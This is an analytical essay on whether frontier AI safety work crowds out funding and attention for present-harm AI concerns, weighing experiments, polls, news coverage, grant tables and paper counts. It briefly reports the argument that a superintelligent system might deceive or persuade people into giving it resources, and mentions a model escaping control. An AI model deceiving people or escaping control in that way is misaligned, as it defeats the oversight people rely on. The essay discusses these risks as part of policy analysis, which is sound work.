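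Among people who work on AI safety, the frontier safety vision is much stronger than its rivals. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, writes that AI safety has a much stronger supply of trained people than neighbouring subjects such as gradual disempowerment and AI-assisted coups. For many of these subjects, he writes, the supply is "almost nonexistent". Some employers pay new technical safety researchers around $1 million a year, including shares. MacAskill wants more people to work on the neglected subjects, which gives him a reason to stress the gap, but he also knows the field well and supports work on AI safety.

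*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers on AI safety with papers on AI ethics and finds the language of catastrophic risk only in the safety papers. Working conditions and the environment get much more attention in the ethics papers. The normal-technology view may be the most common one in many ordinary businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries already thought much as they did, although executives who disagreed were probably less likely to contact them.

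These findings are compatible because they concern different groups. Suppose safety research receives 1 per cent of AI spending, and 80 per cent of safety funding goes to preventing catastrophe from frontier models. The frontier safety vision would then dominate safety research while receiving only 0.8 per cent of AI spending. A researcher who wanted to study gradual disempowerment might find almost every funder committed to something else, while an investor might never have to think about safety.

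## The argument that frontier safety crowds out other concerns

Many critics believe the frontier safety vision has taken a great deal of funding and attention away from other concerns, though it could dominate safety research without doing so. They argued this most forcefully in 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training and the one-sentence statement on extinction. That June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, complained that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking the discussion of what regulation is for. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said that a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from problems they could start working on at once. In October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical harms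 first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

The argument came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that constant attention to such scenarios had made AI's existing harms worse (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), an academic version of the argument, calls talk of extinction an ideological distraction from surveillance and concentrated power, and warns that people may come to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse.

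Most of these critics say that distraction happens but don't explain how. An exception is *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by three academics in Canada and a Google vice-president. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to gather around one subject. Regulators focused on superintelligence may then write rules that are poorly suited to other risks. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system under control but make it harder to examine models or prevent monopolies.

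### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument makes five claims:

1. Attention and money for dealing with AI risk are limited.
2. The frontier safety vision has gained a larger part of them.
3. The gain came from other AI concerns and not from elsewhere.
4. Those concerns lost something they would otherwise have had.
5. The loss was unwarranted.

The first two claims do not imply the others, because money for frontier safety may come from donors who would never have paid for research on biased hiring software. Critics usually defend the first two and assume the others follow.

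*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a different version of the argument, with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from real harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for most of the effects. They also doubt that the effects would cause distraction even if they occurred, since attention is not always zero-sum, but they concede that some distraction is possible. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

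Their version captures the critics' suspicions about who benefits. It is less useful for measuring how much attention other concerns lost, because it does not cover where the attention to frontier safety came from.

### A worked example

Suppose frontier safety work receives 10 units of money and work on other AI risks receives 40. If frontier funding then rises to 30, the effect on the other work depends on where the extra 20 units came from.

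| | Frontier work | Other work | Total | Other work's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Fixed total | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| New money | 30 | 40 | 70 | 57% |
| Spillover | 30 | 45 | 75 | 60% |

If total funding is fixed, the other work loses 20 units, which is crowding out. If frontier safety is funded with new money, the other work loses nothing, although its share falls from 80 to 57 per cent. If there is spillover, meaning that interest in one AI risk makes funders more interested in AI risks generally, the other work gains 5 units. Its share falls in all three cases, so a falling share alone does not prove crowding out.

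The table compares each outcome with the past, but the argument is about what would have happened without frontier safety work. If other work had been on course to grow from 40 to 60 but stayed at 40 because frontier work attracted the new donors, it lost 20 units without any visible decline. Conversely, other work might fall to 20 because its main funder had already decided to leave the field, in which case frontier safety did not cause the decline.

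Concerns about AI can be what economists call substitutes, where one takes the place of the other, or complements, where people want both together. A legislative committee with time for one hearing has to choose between extinction risk and facial recognition as its topic, but whistleblower protection would help with both. Swoboda and colleagues give an example of a trade-off. Someone worried about discrimination may want developers to remove biased material from training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI may think this would not help.

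### Whether worry runs out

Psychologists call a version of the first claim the "finite pool of worry". Under this hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so a new fear reduces an old one. Under a rival hypothesis, someone frightened by one danger becomes more alert to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) sets out both and describes the earlier evidence as mixed.

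*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic, and in June 2020, during it. The surveys found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than the virus. But there is some evidence that online discussion of climate change and attention to climate news did fall during the pandemic, according to *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people.

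Both findings can be true, because people can stay worried about a subject while reading less about it. Attention is more obviously limited than worry, since it depends on people's time and newspaper space. Surveys of concern therefore test only part of the argument about AI.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

The most direct test of this argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

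Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

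The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The last column corrects for testing 69 hypotheses, a few of which would probably look significant by chance. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 in that column as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
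| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing immediate harm too. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

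In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment did not replicate this. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible. The article's title is therefore more definite than its text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Hoes was also more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

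The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers worry less about other AI harms. They are much weaker evidence about legislators and funders. Participants could rate every risk as high, but a foundation that gives a million dollars to one group cannot give the same money to another. Participants read five headlines, while an official may spend years among colleagues and lobbyists who all talk about the same danger. Also, because the control group read nothing, the experiments could not show whether editors print stories about extinction in place of stories about bias.

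More intensive exposure can change minds much further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard University book talk that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. The audience had chosen to attend, so the figures do not represent the public. But legislators often learn about AI from long briefings, and nobody has tested how these affect their interest in other harms.

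*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the effect on institutions an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms less visible.

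At least one prominent supporter of the distraction argument has given it up. Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, welcomed the experiments and wrote that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also no longer believed that distraction was happening among campaigners, because since 2023 people concerned with AI safety and those concerned with AI ethics had often benefited from each other's policy efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

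### Five kinds of evidence from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a study that Grunewald published on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023. Grunewald had noticed that both sides were arguing about whether concern over extinction distracts from other AI risks without looking at any data, and collected five kinds of evidence: policy, internet searches, social media followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. Grunewald worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

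The policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". At the Bletchley Park summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said other international meetings and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

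Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in 14 other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. For ten of them, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a series usually varies), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in the linguist Emily Bender, a well-known critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1. Grunewald treated copyright as the only possible case of distraction among the harms, but the estimate for AI ethics was also slightly negative across its whole margin of error.

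The model behind these estimates is weak, as Grunewald acknowledged. It assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affects both interest in extinction and interest in the other topics. A televised Senate hearing could easily raise interest in extinction and in algorithmic bias on the same day, and the estimates would wrongly imply that one increase had caused the other. Search figures also measure public curiosity, which may have little to do with a regulator's priorities.

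Critics of AI companies gained followers on Twitter at least as fast during and after the wave of extinction coverage as before it. Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan all saw sudden increases. This fits the spillover case, although the launch of ChatGPT and its successors was also drawing people to every kind of commentator on AI.

Grants had not fallen either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which is almost four times as much per year. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding, but they could not show a slower shift, because foundations can take many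 months to decide on a grant. They also cover only organisations that already had sympathetic funders.

The comparison with environmentalism is weak evidence on whether frontier safety crowds out other concerns. People who campaign against local air pollution seldom accuse climate campaigners of distracting from their cause, although air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Grunewald suspected this was because few environmentalists care only about present harms, not because they had checked that work on climate change took nothing from other causes.

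Together, the five kinds of evidence make a sudden, general loss in 2023 unlikely. But they came only months after the change they were meant to measure, so the later record of grants and laws is a better test of a gradual loss.

### What newspapers covered and what people fear

The risk of extinction from AI gained attention in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* notes that by the end of that year it had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. But the rise in public attention did not last. Grunewald found that searches for extinction and for the best-known people warning of it had already fallen back, while searches for several present harms were still rising.

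News coverage shows a similar balance. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to summarise the negative effects of AI that each article described, then sorted the 36,793 effects it found in 12,385 articles into seven categories. In the United States, 37.3 per cent of articles mentioned social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1 per cent mentioned malicious use, and about 20 per cent mentioned failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes the fear of losing control of them.

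Even the 20 per cent overstates the coverage of extinction, because the category also includes chatbots with safeguards that are easy to break. Left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about such ordinary weaknesses, while right-leaning ones wrote more about catastrophe. The study could use only articles that were free to read, about a sixth of those it identified. It also combined nearly three years of coverage, so it cannot show whether one subject displaced another during that time. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that extinction pushed other harms out of the news.

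Some people who fear an AI catastrophe think their message has failed with the public. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each question showed four of 18 messages, which covered six themes, and respondents picked the most and least persuasive. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst overall.

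Trippenbach and colleagues also found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. A present harm seems to have increased interest in regulating AI generally. The team includes campaigners who want public support for measures against catastrophic risks, which gives them a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also a stake in the strategy they recommend.

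Public fear of extinction has probably grown since then. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose among American liberals from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent.

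There is little sign that fear of extinction has made liberals calmer about AI's other dangers, as we would expect if it used up people's worry about AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. Jobs also remained a major worry in a September CBS News survey, *Will AI harm humans?*, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

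The trends are not all consistent. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites research by a campaign group, the Seismic Foundation, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach, who works for the same foundation, says this concern has held steady at around 60 per cent. Differences in wording may explain the gap, and are a reason to distrust any single trend.

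Some of the new concern about AI may have replaced concern about other issues, such as climate change, rather than about other AI risks. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of AI's effects on politics and the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism. This ranking does not show that attention moved from one issue to another, but Richards and colleagues warned of such a shift in 2023, saying that making extinction a global priority would distract from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. If the attention came from climate change, it did not come from algorithmic bias, so this part of their warning weakens the claim that the gain came at the expense of other AI concerns.

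### Whether companies benefit from fear

Many critics also say that fear of extinction helps the companies that warn of it. Timnit Gebru told Democracy Now!, in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that company leaders market their systems as "superpowerful" instead of discussing how unreliable they are. In her view, they also lobby to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. The science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed (*We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

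Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would be risky, since frightened voters and politicians usually want more regulation. They add that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products. The owner of the Fukushima plant also played down its dangers.

The comparison with tobacco is not quite fair, because being deadly does not make a cigarette more attractive. An AI system that might threaten humanity sounds extremely capable, and investors pay for capability. But nobody has shown that they invest because AI sounds dangerous. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise than fear.

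Company leaders have also used the distraction argument. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, worried that speculation about the future would crowd out nearer problems. Meta was releasing models that anyone could download, and rules against open release would have hurt it. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction a distraction. A company may benefit from talk of extinction if it hopes for licences that few competitors could obtain, or from dismissing such talk if it expects to bear the cost of new rules.

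Even if fear improves a company's image, it does not necessarily crowd out other concerns. Gebru's complaint would be an example of crowding out only if companies had used the fear to weaken or delay rules on present harms that would otherwise have passed. That is possible, but someone would have to show it for a particular law.

### Crowding out in the other direction

Richards and colleagues claim that prioritising extinction risk may impair work on known harms, but "The converse is not true", because work on surveillance or manipulation also makes a catastrophe less likely. Some people who want to halt AI development believe the opposite. They argue that a halt would give society time to deal with unemployment and discrimination, while removing bias from a model would do nothing to stop a later one from escaping control.

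Both claims assume that the speaker's preferred policy would help everyone, and neither has much evidence behind it. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read only about immediate harms, but their published test of distraction measures the effect of extinction headlines.

Supporters of the frontier safety vision complain that attention to other AI concerns has hurt their cause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has said that small modern issues derailed efforts to prevent extinction. Others think that arguments about bias made "safety" a partisan word in Washington, so that some officials stopped listening before they heard about catastrophic risks. If they are right, arguments about present harms reduced the audience for the frontier safety vision without reducing its funding.

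A more serious possibility is that promises of economic growth crowd out both frontier safety and other concerns about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public does not rank AI among its main concerns, lobbying and the administration's views decide policy, and that in the United States both favour faster AI development. They point to new political funds that support candidates opposed to AI regulation.

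Companies spend far more on developing AI than anyone spends on its risks, so people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction may be competing for a small budget when a slightly larger one would pay for both. But a donor who has already set aside a fixed sum for AI risk still has to divide it between the two concerns, however much companies spend on AI development.

### When a loss would be justified

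Even if frontier safety did take money from other work, critics would still have to show that the money did more good there. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but is so unlikely that governments sensibly spend little on it. They would let research on extinction by AI continue, but give it lower priority than climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

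Their estimate of the risk rested partly on the limits of AI in 2023, when models were easily fooled and made simple errors of logic. AI has improved greatly since then, which weakens that part of their case. They also argued that AI would need people until machines ran the mines, power stations and chip factories, and that people would have many chances to intervene before then. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligent system might persuade or deceive people into giving it what it needed.

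Grunewald came to think that the debate about distraction was itself a distraction from the question of how large the risks are. That goes a little too far, because a funder can waste money on a serious problem, and a concern can lose support for bad reasons even when a rival deserves more. But much of the dispute does come from disagreement about the size of the risks. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at one in a million could agree on every figure in a foundation's accounts and still disagree about whether moving the 20 units was a mistake.

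## What funding and research agendas show

Grunewald's grant figures end in November 2023, too early to show a slow shift in what foundations support. Funders have since committed far larger sums, and researchers have sorted several thousand papers on AI safety and AI ethics by subject. These records are a better test of whether frontier safety took money or researchers away from other AI risks.

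### Who pays for frontier safety work

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (courses, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field), and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. A commitment can cover several years, so some of this money will reach grantees later.

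The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an informal digest for people seeking grants, compares Coefficient Giving with other charitable funders. The table gives the bulletin's figures in millions of dollars and leaves out two small funds that have a figure for only one year.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
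| SFF | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided 74 per cent of the money in 2025 and will provide 56 per cent in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total, so ten equal funders would score 10. AI safety funding scored about 1.8 in 2025 and scores about 2.6 in 2026, so it has become less concentrated but still depends on very few funders.

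Many of the numbers are guesses. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $49 million higher than the funder's own. The bulletin's 2026 figure for Longview, which mostly advises other donors, is double the total for the first half of the year. The rows are also not fully independent, because some share donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds SFF and is one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, as is Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety, so not all of it supports frontier safety.

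The table also leaves out companies and governments. AI companies pay for a great deal of safety research through salaries and computing power, but they don't publish totals that could be added to the table. Britain funded its own taskforce, but Transformer reports that federal funding agencies in the United States have little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations outside the companies turn to donors.

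### Ten foundations and $500 million

The largest new source of money for other AI concerns is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar. They promised $500 million over five years. When the coalition began in 2025, the MacArthur Foundation listed the group's priorities as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each foundation makes its own "aligned" grants, and the group also makes grants from a pooled fund.

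Reports differ on how many organisations received the first pooled grants, probably because the members published different versions of the announcement. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names seven organisations that received $500,000 each. The Ford Foundation's version lists ten, including the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, and gives a total of 12 grantees. The other two are presumably Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America, which share the work on AI Civics, a $3 million programme that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. The ten $500,000 grants and AI Civics add up to $8 million.

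The $18 million in the headline therefore included $10 million that nobody had yet received. Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for that money on 10 September, with a deadline of 21 October. Separately, MacArthur Foundation's *$10 million to advance AI by and for people* announced aligned grants to eight organisations. Three of them (AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center) also received money from the pooled fund or led work it paid for, so on this side of the field, too, some organisations are funded repeatedly.

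Some of the largest figures in this debate describe money that no charity has received.

| Source | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety, 2025 | $351 million | Commitments to grantees |
| Humanity AI, 2025 to 2030 | $500 million | A pledge |
| Humanity AI pooled fund, May 2026 | $8 million | Grants announced |
| Humanity AI open call | $10 million | Money set aside |
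| Anthropic's planned fund | 5% of its shares | A pledge of shares |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About $130 billion | The estimated value of shares |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025 and at most a tenth of what it expected to commit in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the funding gap between the two sets of concerns, because the ten foundations already supported work on discrimination, labour and privacy, as do universities, unions and legal charities that don't describe it as AI funding. But the foundations may have made some of the aligned grants even without the coalition, in which case the new money would total less than $500 million.

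Transformer puts the computing cost of training one frontier model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year.

### Whether frontier safety took the money

*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, an increase of over 50 per cent from 2024. Frontier safety's share grew, but total giving to its other causes also rose by at least $150 million or so, assuming that the overall totals and the AI safety figures count grants in the same way.

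The same seems true in 2026. A forum post, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, notes that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly work on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion. It described the increase as a one-off surge.

Those causes are mostly not rival AI concerns, though, and little in Moskovitz and Tuna's record suggests that they would have paid for research on biased algorithms if nobody had persuaded them to worry about catastrophe. They came to AI through effective altruism, while Humanity AI's founders mostly came to it from long-standing programmes on democracy, work, education and the arts. The two groups of donors had different interests before either spent much on AI. Money for the second group's concerns has also grown in absolute terms, from the $200 million that ten foundations announced in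 2023 to $500 million. This looks more like the "new money" case than the "fixed total" case, although a pledge is weaker evidence than a payment.

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from a frontier AI company. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits that provide local services, arts or journalism. An earlier round of the same size began with $40.5 million for 208 organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. These grants help communities explore AI and do not oblige them to use any company's products. They are not safety grants, but they are not quite what supporters of the present-harms view want either, because an arts charity that experiments with AI is unlikely to investigate the company whose shares paid for its grant.

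The most direct competition for funding may still be to come. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Its co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and early employees could have their donations matched three to one. Anthropic has mentioned the labour market as a possible use of the fund and says that much of its safety research will continue inside the company. Since nobody has divided this money between causes, advocates of every view of AI risk can compete for it. Spending nearly all of it on frontier safety would not prove crowding out, but it would be much better evidence than anything in the accounts so far.

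### Sorting 6,442 papers

Money could also change what researchers study. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted papers on safety and ethics and measured how often their authors worked together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general, five cover language processing, and three cover ethics or safety.

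They first filtered the papers using 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "red teaming", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". At least one term appeared in 11,831 papers. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, this filter caught most relevant papers but had false positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. They therefore had a language model read the titles and abstracts and reject papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. The model agreed with each of two human checkers on more than 90 per cent of 120 sample decisions.

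Each paper's score was the number of safety terms it matched divided by the total number of terms it matched from the two lists. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 were mixed.

Ethics had slightly more papers than safety, which we would not expect if frontier safety had pushed ethics out of academic research. But the near-equality depends partly on which conferences were counted. Two that specialise in ethics supplied 1,349 of the papers, while the one devoted to secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied only 112. Without the two ethics conferences, safety would probably have had a clear lead.

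Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. They had good reason to, because preprints may not represent what a research community accepts, many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice, and there is no obvious way to find all the relevant ones. But safety researchers rely heavily on preprints, company reports and forum posts, so the count probably misses a larger share of their work than of ethics research.

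The safety list is also much broader than the frontier safety vision. It includes explainability, testing and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) as well as existential risk. Roytburg and Miller do not give the number of papers about catastrophe, but it must be well below 2,874.

### How far apart the two groups are

To measure separation, Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, linking any two who had written a paper together. Homophily, the share of links that join people of the same kind, was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

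To check whether such figures could arise by chance, they then compared the real network with two null models, artificial networks that keep some of its features but scramble the feature of interest. The first kept every link and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of links but changed who was linked to whom. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real network had significantly higher homophily than either.

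Safety and ethics researchers clearly work apart, but 83.1 per cent probably overstates how far. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject, yet 51 per cent of authors in the network had mixed records. By their definition, a purely safety author cannot have written a paper with a purely ethics author, because the joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. The three percentages are consistent if every author in the calculation belongs to one of two groups. There would then be about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for each link across the divide, and 4.9 links out of 5.9 is 83.1 per cent. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have counted mixed authors on the side they lean towards, so many of the people they treat as separate have worked on both subjects.

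The method also builds in some of the similarity it measures. Suppose two researchers each write two papers, one of which they write together. The joint paper counts towards both of their scores, so they are likely to get the same label even if they chose every topic at random. Shuffling labels among authors removes this effect from the null model but not from the real network, which makes the real network look more divided by comparison. A stricter test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

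Well-connected people hold most research networks together, and the links between AI safety and ethics depend on them only slightly more than chance would suggest. The 5 per cent of authors with the most links, about 230 people, lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4 per cent. The paper's abstract states that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results give this figure for authors.

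The distances between researchers are more informative. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels are assigned at random. They connect only 15 per cent of pairs within ethics, so the distance between the fields is not unusually large.

These results suggest division more than displacement. The two communities produce similar numbers of conference papers and mostly collaborate within their own side, which could happen without either taking anything from the other. Displacement would show up more clearly in careers, for example if researchers left ethics for better-paid safety jobs or doctoral students changed subject when grants did. Roytburg and Miller did not follow individuals over time.

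### How varied safety research is

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers to find out which risks safety researchers study. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined a term for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search found 2,666 papers, and they added another 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. They then excluded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not clearly state the need for safe AI as their motivation, or applied only to one narrow use.

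They sorted the remaining papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as when an image classifier learns from wrongly labelled photographs or fails on a blurred one. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring and included research on how a model reaches its answers. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", included some of the work closest to the fear of losing control, such as research on designing systems that let people correct them.

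Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends older kinds of safety engineering and that people can work on it without believing in existential risk. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk will drive away researchers, mislead the public, and make people who doubt catastrophic predictions resist safety measures in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's evidence for variety is good, but their search terms helped produce it. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and control engineering, and many people who use it would not call themselves AI safety researchers. They acknowledge that the review leaves out most preprints and all forum discussions, where much work on catastrophic risk first appears. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit and before most of the recent growth in funding. The review shows that work on catastrophic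 risk had not taken over peer-reviewed safety research by then, but it doesn't cover what Coefficient Giving's hundreds of millions of dollars have paid for since.

### A small circle

A field can be a monoculture even if it takes no funding away from neighbouring fields. Transformer criticises AI safety at length for being a monoculture, although Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving. It describes a community in which donors, researchers and company staff often know one another well, and many live and work within a few miles of each other around San Francisco.

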